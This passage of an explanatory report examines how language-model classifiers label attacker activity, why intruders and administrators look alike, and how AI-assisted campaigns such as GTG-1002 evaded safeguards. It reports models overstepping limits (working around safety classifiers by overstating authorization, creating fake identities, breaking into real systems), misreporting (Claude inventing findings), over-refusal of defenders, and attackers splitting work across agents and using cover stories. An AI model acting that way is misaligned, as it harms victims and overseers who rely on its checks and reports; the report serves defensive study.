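A classifier that works from summaries depends on how good they are, as one of this classifier's failures may show. The chosen technique was Power Settings, which covers attackers who interfere with a computer's ability to sleep, restart or shut down. The summary described someone creating "malicious events or scripts that execute at system reboot", and the classifier proposed three techniques for running scripts, two of them at startup or in response to events. Gizzarelli blames the summary for being too vague. Another possibility is that GPT-4o didn't follow its instructions and created a startup script, in which case the classifier was right and the answer key was wrong.

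Lupinacci and colleagues tested a more recent system, Trace2ATT&CK, on a larger set of 347 Linux tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of scripts that each imitate one ATT&CK technique. They ran the tests and recorded what happened in the operating system's kernel, the core program that starts processes and controls access to files and the network. The tests produced an average of more than 62,000 lines of raw log each, so the software reduced these to a graph showing which processes ran which commands and which commands triggered others. A language model then read the graph and returned five techniques, ranked by confidence, with an explanation for each.

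Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial model from June 2026, included the right technique among its five guesses in 90.91% of the tests. The best of seven models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, gpt-oss-120b, scored 66.57%. For the 214 tests whose answer was a specific sub-technique, the figures were 74.76% and 46.26%. The gap between the two models suggests that much of the error in older studies came from weak models rather than the task itself. These scores are lenient because they count a test as correct if any of the five guesses is right. When the locally run models included the right technique, they usually ranked it first or second, but a monitor that acted only on the top guess would still be wrong more often than these scores suggest.

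More than half of the tests, 181 of the 347, failed to run properly, mostly because a program was missing or the user lacked permission. The best local model identified the technique slightly more often in the failed tests (68.5%) than in the successful ones (64.5%), but it identified the exact sub-technique much less often (31% against 60%). Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that an attacker's general aim is often recognizable before the attack is complete. That may be true, but a failed test differs from the first few minutes of an attack because its log can still include commands that the script tried without success. To find out how early a labeler can recognize a technique, researchers would have to cut the logs off at different points.

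### Harmless activity

Almost everything in a honeypot is suspicious, since legitimate users have no reason to be there. Researchers like honeypots because they don't have to search for attacks among ordinary logs, but their labelers therefore get almost no practice with such logs.

Boffa and colleagues hardly tested on harmless work. Their "Harmless" category made up only 2.5% of the words in their labeled data, and even those words came from sessions on a honeypot. In one, somebody printed the word "pwned", hacker slang for having taken over a machine.

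Lupinacci and colleagues gave the system only attacks and told it when each one took place. Their prompt informed the model that the activity was an attack and asked for the five best-fitting techniques, with no option to answer that none applied. The model would presumably return five techniques even for the log of a nightly backup. This design is reasonable for a system meant to help analysts after something else has raised an alarm. A monitor that reads every session would need a labeler that can answer that no technique applies.

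Ozkok and colleagues provide a rare measurement of false positives. They separately asked GPT-4 whether the data contained obfuscation, which is an ATT&CK technique. It recognized all the obfuscated database requests, but it also reported obfuscation in 191 of the 551 request bodies that had none (34.66%). Quotation marks and ordinary data formats caused some of these errors. Obfuscation was one of the most common techniques among the accounts Anthropic banned, so a monitor might well be set up to look for it, but with a similar error rate it would flag a great deal of normal code. GPT-4 is an old model and a current one would probably do better, but confirming that requires a test on harmless material.

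Some of the database requests came from services such as Shodan, which scan the internet for research purposes, rather than from attackers. Ozkok and colleagues graded the labels for these requests together with the rest, so a correct label in their study doesn't always correspond to an attack. Grading them together still makes sense for testing whether GPT-4 can name a behavior, because scanning is the same behavior whoever does it.

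### Plain language

Shell commands share few words with ordinary English. Boffa and colleagues took 50,000 different words from attack logs and 50,000 from the English Wikipedia and found only 71 in common. Even harmless shell sessions shared only 448 words with the attack logs. The overlap is small partly because attack logs are full of random file names and similar strings, and about 90% of their words appear only once. Training a classifier on attack logs would do little to prepare it for a request such as "list the user accounts".

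The attacks are also simpler than what a person with an AI agent might attempt. Bridges and colleagues cite a honeypot deployment in which basic scanning scripts accounted for 99.2% of activity. A labeler can do very well on such data without ever handling a session in which an agent tries something, reads the error message and changes its approach.

Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for plain language in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*. They took 2,076 sentences from 83 reports on cyberattacks and labeled each with the techniques it described. Of these, 795 described no technique, so the models could also err by identifying one where there was none. Of the rest, 40% described more than one.

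The best of seven openly available models did poorly, with an F1 score of 0.22. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Larger models did better, but giving the models examples or asking them to reason step by step made no significant difference.

This probably underestimates what is possible today. The best model was DeepSeek-V2.5, which is about two years old, and the researchers ran all seven models in compressed form to save memory. They tested no commercial models, and in Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment a commercial model beat the best local one by 24 percentage points. The scoring was also much stricter than in the studies that allowed three or five guesses, because every extra label counted against the model.

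However, an incident report may be easier to label than a request. Its author is a security analyst who knows that an attack took place and describes what the attacker did, often in MITRE's vocabulary. Users only state what they want and can leave out their purpose and most of the details.

A provider's labeler could read the agent's commands and their results as well as the request. The request might make the aim clearer, and the commands would show what happened, so the two together may well be easier to label than either alone. None of these studies tried this, so we can only guess how well their labelers would do on an agent's transcripts.

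### Disagreement between experts

Scoring a labeler requires correct answers, and experts don't always agree on them. In Ryan and colleagues' study, two researchers labeled the sentences, compared samples of their work, and reviewed 981 sentences where agreement had been low. Their agreement then averaged 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is substantial by the usual convention, but for 49 of the 114 techniques in the data, agreement was still below their own threshold of 0.7.

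Some of a labeler's apparent errors will therefore be defensible alternatives. In step 4 of the example, if a researcher recorded Credentials In Files as the only correct answer, Data from Local System would count as wrong, although the agent did gather data from the local system. Every test in Trace2ATT&CK's evaluation has a single correct technique, which is one reason Lupinacci and colleagues allow five answers. Ozkok and colleagues give partial credit. Both solutions are sensible, but they make it nearly impossible to compare percentages across studies.

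A monitor might only need to get the tactic right. Confusing two forms of exfiltration doesn't change how urgent a case is, but confusing Discovery with Credential Access does. A useful test would weight errors by how much they change the monitor's assessment of the attack.

### Behavior and intention

ATT&CK describes what attackers do, so its definitions presuppose an attacker. In the prompt that *OntoLogX* uses, Reconnaissance means that "the adversary is trying to gather information" for future operations. A labeler that applies this definition to a network scan has matched the activity without establishing whether an adversary ran the scan.

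*Ambiguous Techniques Overview*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, defines a technique as ambiguous if its observable traces are not enough to establish malicious intent. The Center (2024) gives the example of System Network Configuration Discovery, the technique that covers the ipconfig command. Lupinacci and colleagues give another example, a command that deletes everything in a folder of temporary logs, which could be routine cleanup or an intruder destroying evidence.

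A more accurate labeler would still give the same labels to an intruder stealing a database and an administrator moving one.

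## What distinguishes an intruder's reconnaissance from an administrator's routine work?

Suppose the six requests in the example session come from an administrator whose company is moving its customer database from an office server to a rented one. She has the agent list the hosts and services on the office network to find out which programs depend on the database. She has it look up known flaws in the versions it finds so that she doesn't carry an old vulnerability over to the new server. The new server needs the same user accounts, so she asks for a list of them. She has the agent gather the passwords that the company's applications use to log in, which are stored in configuration files, because they will have to be updated. Then she has it compress an export of the database and copy it to the new host.

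All six labels stay the same, and the agent might run the same commands in the same order as it would for a thief.

A label can also discard details that would help distinguish an intruder from an administrator. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compares two requests for a guide to making software start automatically, one for Windows computers and one for Cisco Meraki network devices. Both requests get the same ATT&CK technique and kill chain stage, so a monitor that kept only those labels would treat them alike. But security experts rated the Windows request low risk and quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request medium risk and quite uncommon.

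### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio (how many times more probable a piece of evidence is in an attack than in legitimate work) tells a monitor how far to adjust its suspicion:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 60% of intruders who steal a database compress it first, and 50% of administrators who move one do the same. The ratio of the two rates is 1.2. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 1,000 before the agent compressed the database, they are 1.2 to 1,000 afterward, so the compression is almost no evidence of an attack. A ratio near one means that a step is about as common in legitimate work as in attacks, though the step may still be essential to the theft.

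The ratio also depends on which legitimate users are used for comparison. Suppose 40% of attack sessions include a network scan, compared with 32% of administrators' server sessions and 0.5% of all legitimate sessions, most of which have nothing to do with servers. The ratio is 80 when attacks are compared with all legitimate sessions, but only 1.25 when they are compared with administrators' server sessions. A scan is therefore mostly evidence that the user is doing server work. If a monitor compared everyone with the average user, many of the people it flagged would be administrators.

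Rarity alone is a poor substitute for the likelihood ratio. Linder and colleagues treat a request that legitimate users seldom make as a weak sign of malice, since plenty of honest work is rare too. One of their examples is installing a certificate that lets a company inspect its encrypted traffic, which typically happens only at setup and renewal. Server migrations are also rare at most companies. The researchers suggest that the ratio of offensive to defensive use might matter more than the frequency of defensive use. That ratio is close to the likelihood ratio, but it also depends on how many attackers and defenders use the service. They relied on experts' estimates of how common each request is, which varied with the experts' careers. They recommend using collected data instead, which an AI provider has in its traffic.

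### Living off the land

Defenders had trouble telling intruders from administrators long before AI agents existed. Security people call it "living off the land" when an intruder relies on administrative tools already installed on the victim's machines. The intruder brings little or no malware for security software to find, and his commands look like routine work. In May 2023, the United States and four allied governments warned that a Chinese state-backed group known as Volt Typhoon was doing this in American critical infrastructure. They published commands the group had used, but cautioned that many of them also appear in legitimate system administration.

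AI agents probably make commands less useful for telling an intruder from an administrator. An intruder typing by hand may have habits that differ from those of the regular staff, such as a favorite tool or a characteristic typing error. If the intruder and the administrator both use the same agent, the same model writes the commands for both. However, the agent's provider can also see the conversation around the commands, including any reason the user gives.

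### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic has published a detailed account of where it tries to draw the line. Its Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, runs alongside classifiers, AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. Anthropic trains them to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity work:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; malware development; log tampering; exfiltration of stolen data | Block |
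| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attempting to break in, normally with permission); exploit development; privilege escalation; lateral movement | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Open-source intelligence (research in public sources); scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
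| Benign use | IT, network and cloud administration; log analysis; installing patches; incident response | Allow |

Reconnaissance falls mostly under low-risk dual use, and much discovery looks like ordinary IT administration. The requests that could give the earliest warning are therefore among those that Anthropic most wants to allow, although it blocks many of the low-risk ones as a deliberate safety margin. Building malware and setting up servers to control it also come before any break-in, but Anthropic prohibits both. A monitor following this scheme would have good grounds to stop the person behind the typical banned account in Guru and colleagues' study, who wanted malware, but much weaker grounds to stop someone who was only choosing a target.

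Unlike ATT&CK, the scheme can put the same command in different categories. It treats copying a company's database to another server as benign cloud administration when the administrator copies it to a rented server, but as prohibited exfiltration of stolen data when an intruder copies it to his own. Under Anthropic's definition, exfiltration depends on whether the data is stolen and whether the destination is outside the owner's control. The command shows neither, so the classifier has to infer both from the rest of the session.

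The categories also reflect both how likely an activity is to be malicious and how much damage it could do. In guidance for its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic describes prohibited activities as "almost always used maliciously". But in its account of Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including defense evasion and data exfiltration. It blocks them anyway because they can do so much harm and often appear in real attacks. That policy is reasonable, but a block alone doesn't show that the user is probably an attacker.

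Later versions of Fable have kept much of the scheme. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, says that the classifiers still target the prohibited and high-risk categories. The main change is that Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that searching compiled programs is more often an offensive technique, used by attackers who don't have the source code. Having the source code changes the likelihood ratio because it suggests that the user works on the program, although this evidence is weak when the software is open-source, since anyone can download it.

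*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks high-risk work such as penetration testing and exploit generation. In early tests it made about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the reduction must have come from requests that the classifiers didn't need to stop. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organizations with legitimate security work to apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

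Linder and colleagues propose a different basis for the decision. They would ignore what users say about their intentions and rate the technical content of each request on five scales:

- how much of an attack the response would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the response would supply
- how much it could help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such requests

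An attacker can't improve his rating with a better story. But an intruder and an administrator who make identical requests get identical ratings by design. The method therefore helps a provider decide how much risk to accept from a request, but it doesn't show which of the two is asking. It also rates requests one at a time, and Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss an attack divided into requests that each contribute little.

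### Evidence from the context

For high-risk work, Anthropic says that context separates the legitimate case from the harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A provider can learn some of that context from what it sees in a session and what it could ask a user to prove, and the assessments in this table are based on both.

| Evidence | Can the provider check it? | How easily can an attacker fake it? |
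|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the target | Control of a public website, yes; ownership of an internal machine, rarely | Hard before a break-in, much easier after one |
| Written authorization and scope | Only by contacting the owner | Very easily |
| The user's verified role | Yes, by vetting the user in advance | With difficulty, though he might steal a vetted account |
| Requests for concealment | Yes, if they occur in the session | He can't disguise some of them, but he may not need to make them |
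| Unexplained changes of target | Often, if the session shows the original target | Fairly easily, by inventing an explanation |
| What happens to the data | The destination, usually; who controls it, often not | Fairly easily at first, less so over time |

Ownership is most useful as evidence at the beginning of an attack. Many web services ask a customer to prove that he controls a domain by publishing a code on it. An AI provider could ask for the same proof before its agent scanned a company's public servers. An attacker who hadn't yet broken in would normally fail, though he might pass once he had taken over the server. The check would also stop some honest users, such as researchers who survey the internet by scanning other people's machines. And it would be of little help with the migration, which begins on an internal network that the provider sees only through the agent.

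Written authorization would settle most cases if providers could verify it. A professional penetration tester usually has a contract that lists the systems he may attack and the dates of the test. However, a provider who receives a copy can't tell from the document whether the client signed it, and a sentence claiming permission is even weaker evidence. The operators of GTG-1002, for example, gave Claude a false cover story.

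Models nevertheless respond to such claims. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two prompts that both asked them to collect files likely to contain credentials from a company's cloud storage and then delete the audit logs. The prompts differed only in their preamble, but the models refused one and complied with the other. Anthropic reports that in its own testing, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

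A verified role is harder to fake than a claimed one. Anthropic, for example, asks applicants to its verification program for identity details, a description of their security work and an attestation to certain security controls. But the provider can't tell from a person's role whether a particular job is authorized, since a qualified tester may attack a company that never hired him. An ordinary administrator may also have no reason to seek verification as a security professional before moving a database.

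A request for concealment is stronger evidence of an intruder than most of the six steps in the example. Moving a database doesn't require deleting the audit logs, while an intruder has an obvious reason to delete them. The experts who rated the cloud storage request for Linder and colleagues considered it atypical of routine defensive work, partly because of the log deletion. But companies also hire "red teams" to imitate attackers, and these may need to hide from the security staff they are testing. Administrators also delete old logs to free up space. If a user never asks for concealment, that is only weak evidence that he is legitimate, because he could remove the traces by hand after the session.

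A change of target is suspicious when it doesn't fit the job. If an administrator began with her company's address range and then asked the agent to scan a supplier's, there would be reason to ask why. But a consultant with several clients might switch between companies all day. The agent, rather than the user, may also have made the change. In the Mexican case that Dragos documented, the AI identified the network of industrial equipment without being asked to look for it, so a monitor should check who expanded the search before treating the expansion as evidence of the user's intentions.

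A transfer to a well-known cloud provider could be theft or a legitimate migration, so the destination may not settle the question, even though it seems like the most direct evidence. Anthropic's definition of exfiltration includes sending stolen data through such providers, and the administrator's new server may well be with one of them. What happens after the transfer would be more informative. In a real migration, someone restores the database, connects the applications to it, tests them and eventually shuts down the old server. A thief would have to do a lot of otherwise pointless work to imitate this. But this evidence appears only after step 6, by which time a thief would already have the data.

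### How often models refuse defenders

A system that can't tell an intruder from an administrator will sometimes refuse people it should help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured such refusals using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams in the United States defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender at an authorized event, so every refusal was a mistake. The study tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the openly available Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

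The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the responses for typical phrases, and counted vague advice as well as outright denials. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden systems against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyze malware, but none of the requests to analyze logs.

Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues sorted real prompts by keyword, so the ones that mentioned exploits may also have asked for riskier things, although the paper describes the two sets as equivalent in meaning. Refusals depended on more than a list of words. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning predicted them fairly well, scoring 0.827 on a scale where 0.5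 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used only the presence of offensive terms or a claim of authorization scored 0.572.

Surprisingly, the models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in a competition, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such claims of authorization. When a prompt contained both offensive terms and a claim of authorization, the models refused half the time. The refusal rate may have been higher with claims because students mentioned their authorization mainly when asking for something sensitive. To test this, Campbell and colleagues rephrased refused prompts to remove the claims, and the rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. That suggests the claims themselves caused some of the refusals. But models don't always give the same answer twice, so part of the drop might have come just from asking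 again.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They regard this as a failure, and for the students it was, but the inference could still be sensible in general. An administrator who is moving her own company's database seldom mentions that she is allowed to. If attackers claim authorization more often than legitimate users do, the claim should make a monitor slightly more suspicious. The competition can't show whether they do, because none of its users were attackers.

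For the same reason, the study doesn't show how often the models would refuse real attackers' requests. If they had refused 80% of them, a refusal would have had a likelihood ratio of about 6.6 and been moderately good evidence of an attack. If they had refused only 12%, about the same rate as for legitimate requests, a refusal would not have been evidence of an attack.

Refusals may do more damage when an agent is working on its own. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a question or do the job by hand, while an agent responding to a break-in might fail silently and report that it had finished. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of agents for attack and defense, a difference between the offensive and defensive refusal rates could come from how refusals are counted. The evaluation stops an attempt at the first refusal that reaches its control software.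 The offensive test counts a refusal only if the attempt failed, but the defensive test counts any refusal, even if the agent got the answer on another try.

Models tend to look better on artificial prompts. *PurpCode* (2025) introduced a model trained to write code safely and tested it on two sets of harmless requests. One was an existing set of 750 prompts for code that could be mistaken for malicious activity, and the other was a new set of 589 short programming requests that contained security terms but had no security purpose. The larger version of the model answered more than 90% of each set. The second set is a good test of whether a model overreacts to security terms, but it is much easier than the migration, where the requests really would be useful to a thief.

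More recent figures from Anthropic come from real traffic: cyber-related sessions with two earlier Claude models, from which a language model picked out the purely defensive ones. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's. Developers had complained about the blocks, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's sample probably left out the hardest cases, because the language model might not have classified a session as purely defensive if it involved gathering passwords and copying a database to an outside server, even if an administrator was running it.

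Anthropic's test of harmful requests shows little about how Fable 5.1's classifiers treat an intruder who is still doing reconnaissance, because its examples came from the prohibited and high-risk categories. The classifiers did so well on the test that it could no longer measure improvement, which shows that they recognize malware and exploits.

Many of the remaining mistakes may come from the classifiers rather than from the model they protect. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas, without the extra safeguards it uses in production. The model refused none of them through the programming interface and 0.34% with the instructions it receives on Anthropic's website. These requests weren't specifically about cybersecurity, but with a model that refuses so rarely, stopping intruders would depend mostly on the monitor around it.

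## Can the agent doing the work recognize an attack by itself?

An agent can only judge by its context, the text a model has available when it generates its next step. This typically includes the user's stated purpose, the names of the systems the agent has accessed, and the results of its commands. A provider's monitor could in principle read all of this too, but a filter that checks one request at a time would miss a contradiction between a command's result and what the user wrote an hour earlier.

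Suppose the database migration is a cover story, and the user is an intruder who says he is moving his own company's data. When the agent scans the network in step 1, the machines' addresses contain another company's name. The account list in step 3 doesn't include anyone with the name he gave. In step 4, he needs the agent to find a working password for the database, which the person in charge of it would normally have. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. For instance, he might be a contractor, or one company might have bought the other. The agent can ask him, which a filter that only reads the traffic can't do, although a well-prepared liar will have an answer ready.

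Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in conversations than previous models did, for instance by asking what something is for before starting to make it. An honest user can answer such a question in a few seconds, and it comes before the agent has done anything harmful.

### What limits the agent's judgment

An agent normally sees only the current session. If the same user had it scan four other companies yesterday, today's context won't show this unless some software adds a record of it. An attacker can also divide the work among several agents, so that each sees only one small task.

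Developers train agents to finish what they start, and this can make them less cautious. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model, to complete the user's task, worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, so they are weak evidence about ordinary sessions, but pressure to finish a task seems to make a model more likely to assume permission it doesn't have.

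Mythos 5 overreached more seriously in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Although no user ordered this, a model that exceeds its own assignment in a fifth of runs may not be a good judge of whether a user is going too far.

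An agent also cannot verify a claim of authorization from inside a session. Providers can partly avoid this problem by deciding in advance who gets the strongest capabilities. For example, OpenAI gave only a limited group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities of its Astra model, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four accidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. Nobody was lying to them, but they were in much the same position as an agent that has been given a cover story, because only the results of their commands could reveal that the premise was false.

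Rescana, a security company, reports that the most recent of the models stopped when it recognized that the system was real, while others exploited weak passwords and published a malicious software package. Newer models may be better at noticing this, but one case is very little evidence. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. The search was for break-ins, so it doesn't show how often a model noticed the mistake in time.

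### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention.

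The attackers built a framework that connected Claude Code to hacking tools, most of them standard open-source programs. The framework divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or testing a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. It also tracked each attack's progress and moved it from one phase to the next.

| Phase | What people did | What Claude did |
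|---|---|---|
| 1. Target selection | Chose the targets and supplied the cover story | Very little |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Gave general direction | Cataloged systems, login mechanisms and possible weaknesses at several targets at once |
| 3. Vulnerability discovery | Reviewed the findings and approved exploitation | Found flaws, wrote and tested exploits, and used them to gain access |
| 4. Credentials and lateral movement | Reviewed the stolen credentials and authorized access to especially sensitive systems | Collected credentials, worked out what each one opened, and moved through the network |
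| 5. Data collection | Approved what to take out | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value |
| 6. Documentation | Apparently handed continuing access to other teams | Kept records throughout the campaign |

The operators' cover story was that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using Claude for defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from phase 3, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

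Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company investigated the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Afterward, it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

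Some of this account is hard to check. Anthropic names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could search for in their own records. It bases the figure of 80 to 90% on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. It also had reason to present the case as a turning point, since it uses the report to argue that defenders need AI too. None of this makes the basic account implausible, and Anthropic is frank about Claude's part in the attack, but the degree of autonomy is less certain than the figure suggests.

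### When could someone have recognized it?

The earliest opportunity was in phase 1. Claude couldn't check whether the operators worked for a security firm, but Anthropic could have asked for proof before allowing the work. Asking for proof wouldn't have required judging the technical requests.

In phase 2, the best evidence was the range of targets. One team would not usually test so many clients at the same time, although a large security firm might well have clients in all these industries. Claude kept the targets in separate contexts, so a monitor would have had to compare sessions to notice the range. The speed of the work, which peaked at several operations per second, showed that software was driving the requests, but this was weaker evidence because legitimate scanning tools are also fast.

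Phases 3 and 4 fit the cover story rather well, because penetration testers also exploit flaws, collect passwords and move through networks. An agent that believed the story had little reason to object to these steps in themselves. It could have asked which systems the client had agreed to have tested, though the operators could have invented a list.

Phase 5 is much harder to explain as defensive testing. A tester may need to show that he could have reached a client's confidential data, but he doesn't need to sort it by its value to an intelligence service. At this point the agent itself had strong evidence of an attack, but the attackers were already inside and the harm window had opened by phase 3.

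Anthropic explains that each task looked legitimate in isolation and that Claude lacked the broader malicious context. That explanation is incomplete, because Claude kept files that tracked the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had taken, and the progress of the attack. These files helped the attackers resume after interruptions. An instance that read such a file would have had a lot of information about the attack on that target, but the file wouldn't have shown whether the target had agreed to a test.

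A monitor comparing sessions could therefore have flagged the activity as suspicious during reconnaissance, while an agent judging by its own context probably couldn't have done so until it was sorting the stolen data. Anthropic doesn't say how far the attackers had got with each target when it detected them, so we can't tell how many intrusions an alarm in phase 2 would have prevented.

### An objection in the Mexican case

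Claude did object during the Mexican intrusions. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the security company Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with Claude among publicly available evidence of recent attacks. The attacker wanted a penetration test of Mexico's federal tax authority and claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that organizations offer for reporting flaws in their systems.

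Claude balked when the hacker told it to delete logs and hide its command history. gu-log's blog post *A Hacker Used Claude to Steal 195 Million Mexican Tax Records* (2026) quotes part of the reply: "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". Claude added that testers have to document what they do in order to report it. SC Media also reports that Claude flagged the requests to delete logs and command history. Claude's reasoning was good because it checked the request against the user's own story.

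After Claude objected, the attacker kept presenting his requests as authorized security research, and Claude eventually complied. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, by the security expert Schneier, quotes a news report that Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks. Gambit later found that 195 million records had been stolen from at least nine public organizations, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026).

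The tax authority and the national electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, so the scale of the theft is disputed. The misuse of Claude is better established, because Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

That sequence suggests the objection alone hadn't led Anthropic to close the accounts. Claude had identified a good reason for suspicion, but the conversation continued. An objection can protect the victim only if the agent maintains it or something outside the conversation acts on it, such as a monitor that counts refusals as evidence.

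The attacker tried OpenAI's models too. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI identified the user's attempts to break its rules and said its tools had refused. But ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* says the attackers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help analyze the stolen data. Both accounts could be right, because a request to scan a government network sounds more like an attack than a request to summarize a spreadsheet, even a stolen one. A model given only the spreadsheet at the end of an attack may have less evidence of it than a model asked to scan the network at the beginning.

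### How often agents refuse attacks and complete legitimate work

A refusal rate means little without a completion rate for legitimate work, because a model could refuse every attack by refusing everything. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports both rates for models working as agents in Claude Code. The test has 61 prompts that violate Anthropic's policy, such as requests for malware or for code to overwhelm a website with traffic. The test also has 61 sensitive or harmless prompts that the model should carry out. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, without the extra safeguards it may add to released models.

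| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

The two columns give a rough likelihood ratio for a refusal. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and failed to complete only 1.6% of the others, so a refusal was at least 56 times more likely when the request was malicious. Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests, yet its ratio is about 280, though that figure is very uncertain because it depends on about two failures in 610 runs. Even so, on prompts like these, a refusal by any of the four models would be strong evidence of an attack.

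Real attackers may not write prompts like these. The examples of malicious requests in Anthropic's test are much more blatant than the requests of GTG-1002, which presented its tasks as routine technical work. The examples of permitted requests include running network reconnaissance tools and testing websites for vulnerabilities, so an agent that helped with GTG-1002's reconnaissance would have been doing the kind of work that the test counts as a success. That is a reasonable choice, but it means a high score doesn't show that an agent can recognize the early stages of an attack.

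The averages also don't show how consistently a model refuses the same prompt. Mythos 5.1 complied in 9.7% of the malicious runs. This could mean that about six of the 61 prompts always worked and the rest never did, in which case repeating a refused request wouldn't help an attacker. But if every prompt worked 9.7% of the time, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

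Results also vary with the type of task. On a set of 112 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, including surveillance and unauthorized data collection, Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, the reverse of their order in the Claude Code test. Anthropic does not report how often the models completed comparable legitimate tasks, so Opus 5's higher refusal rate could partly reflect greater caution in general.

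Other developers' figures may not be directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation of "agentic safe completions". OpenAI uses "safe completion" for a response that helps as far as the model safely can, so it could count a partial answer as a good result where Anthropic might count the same answer as a failure to refuse.

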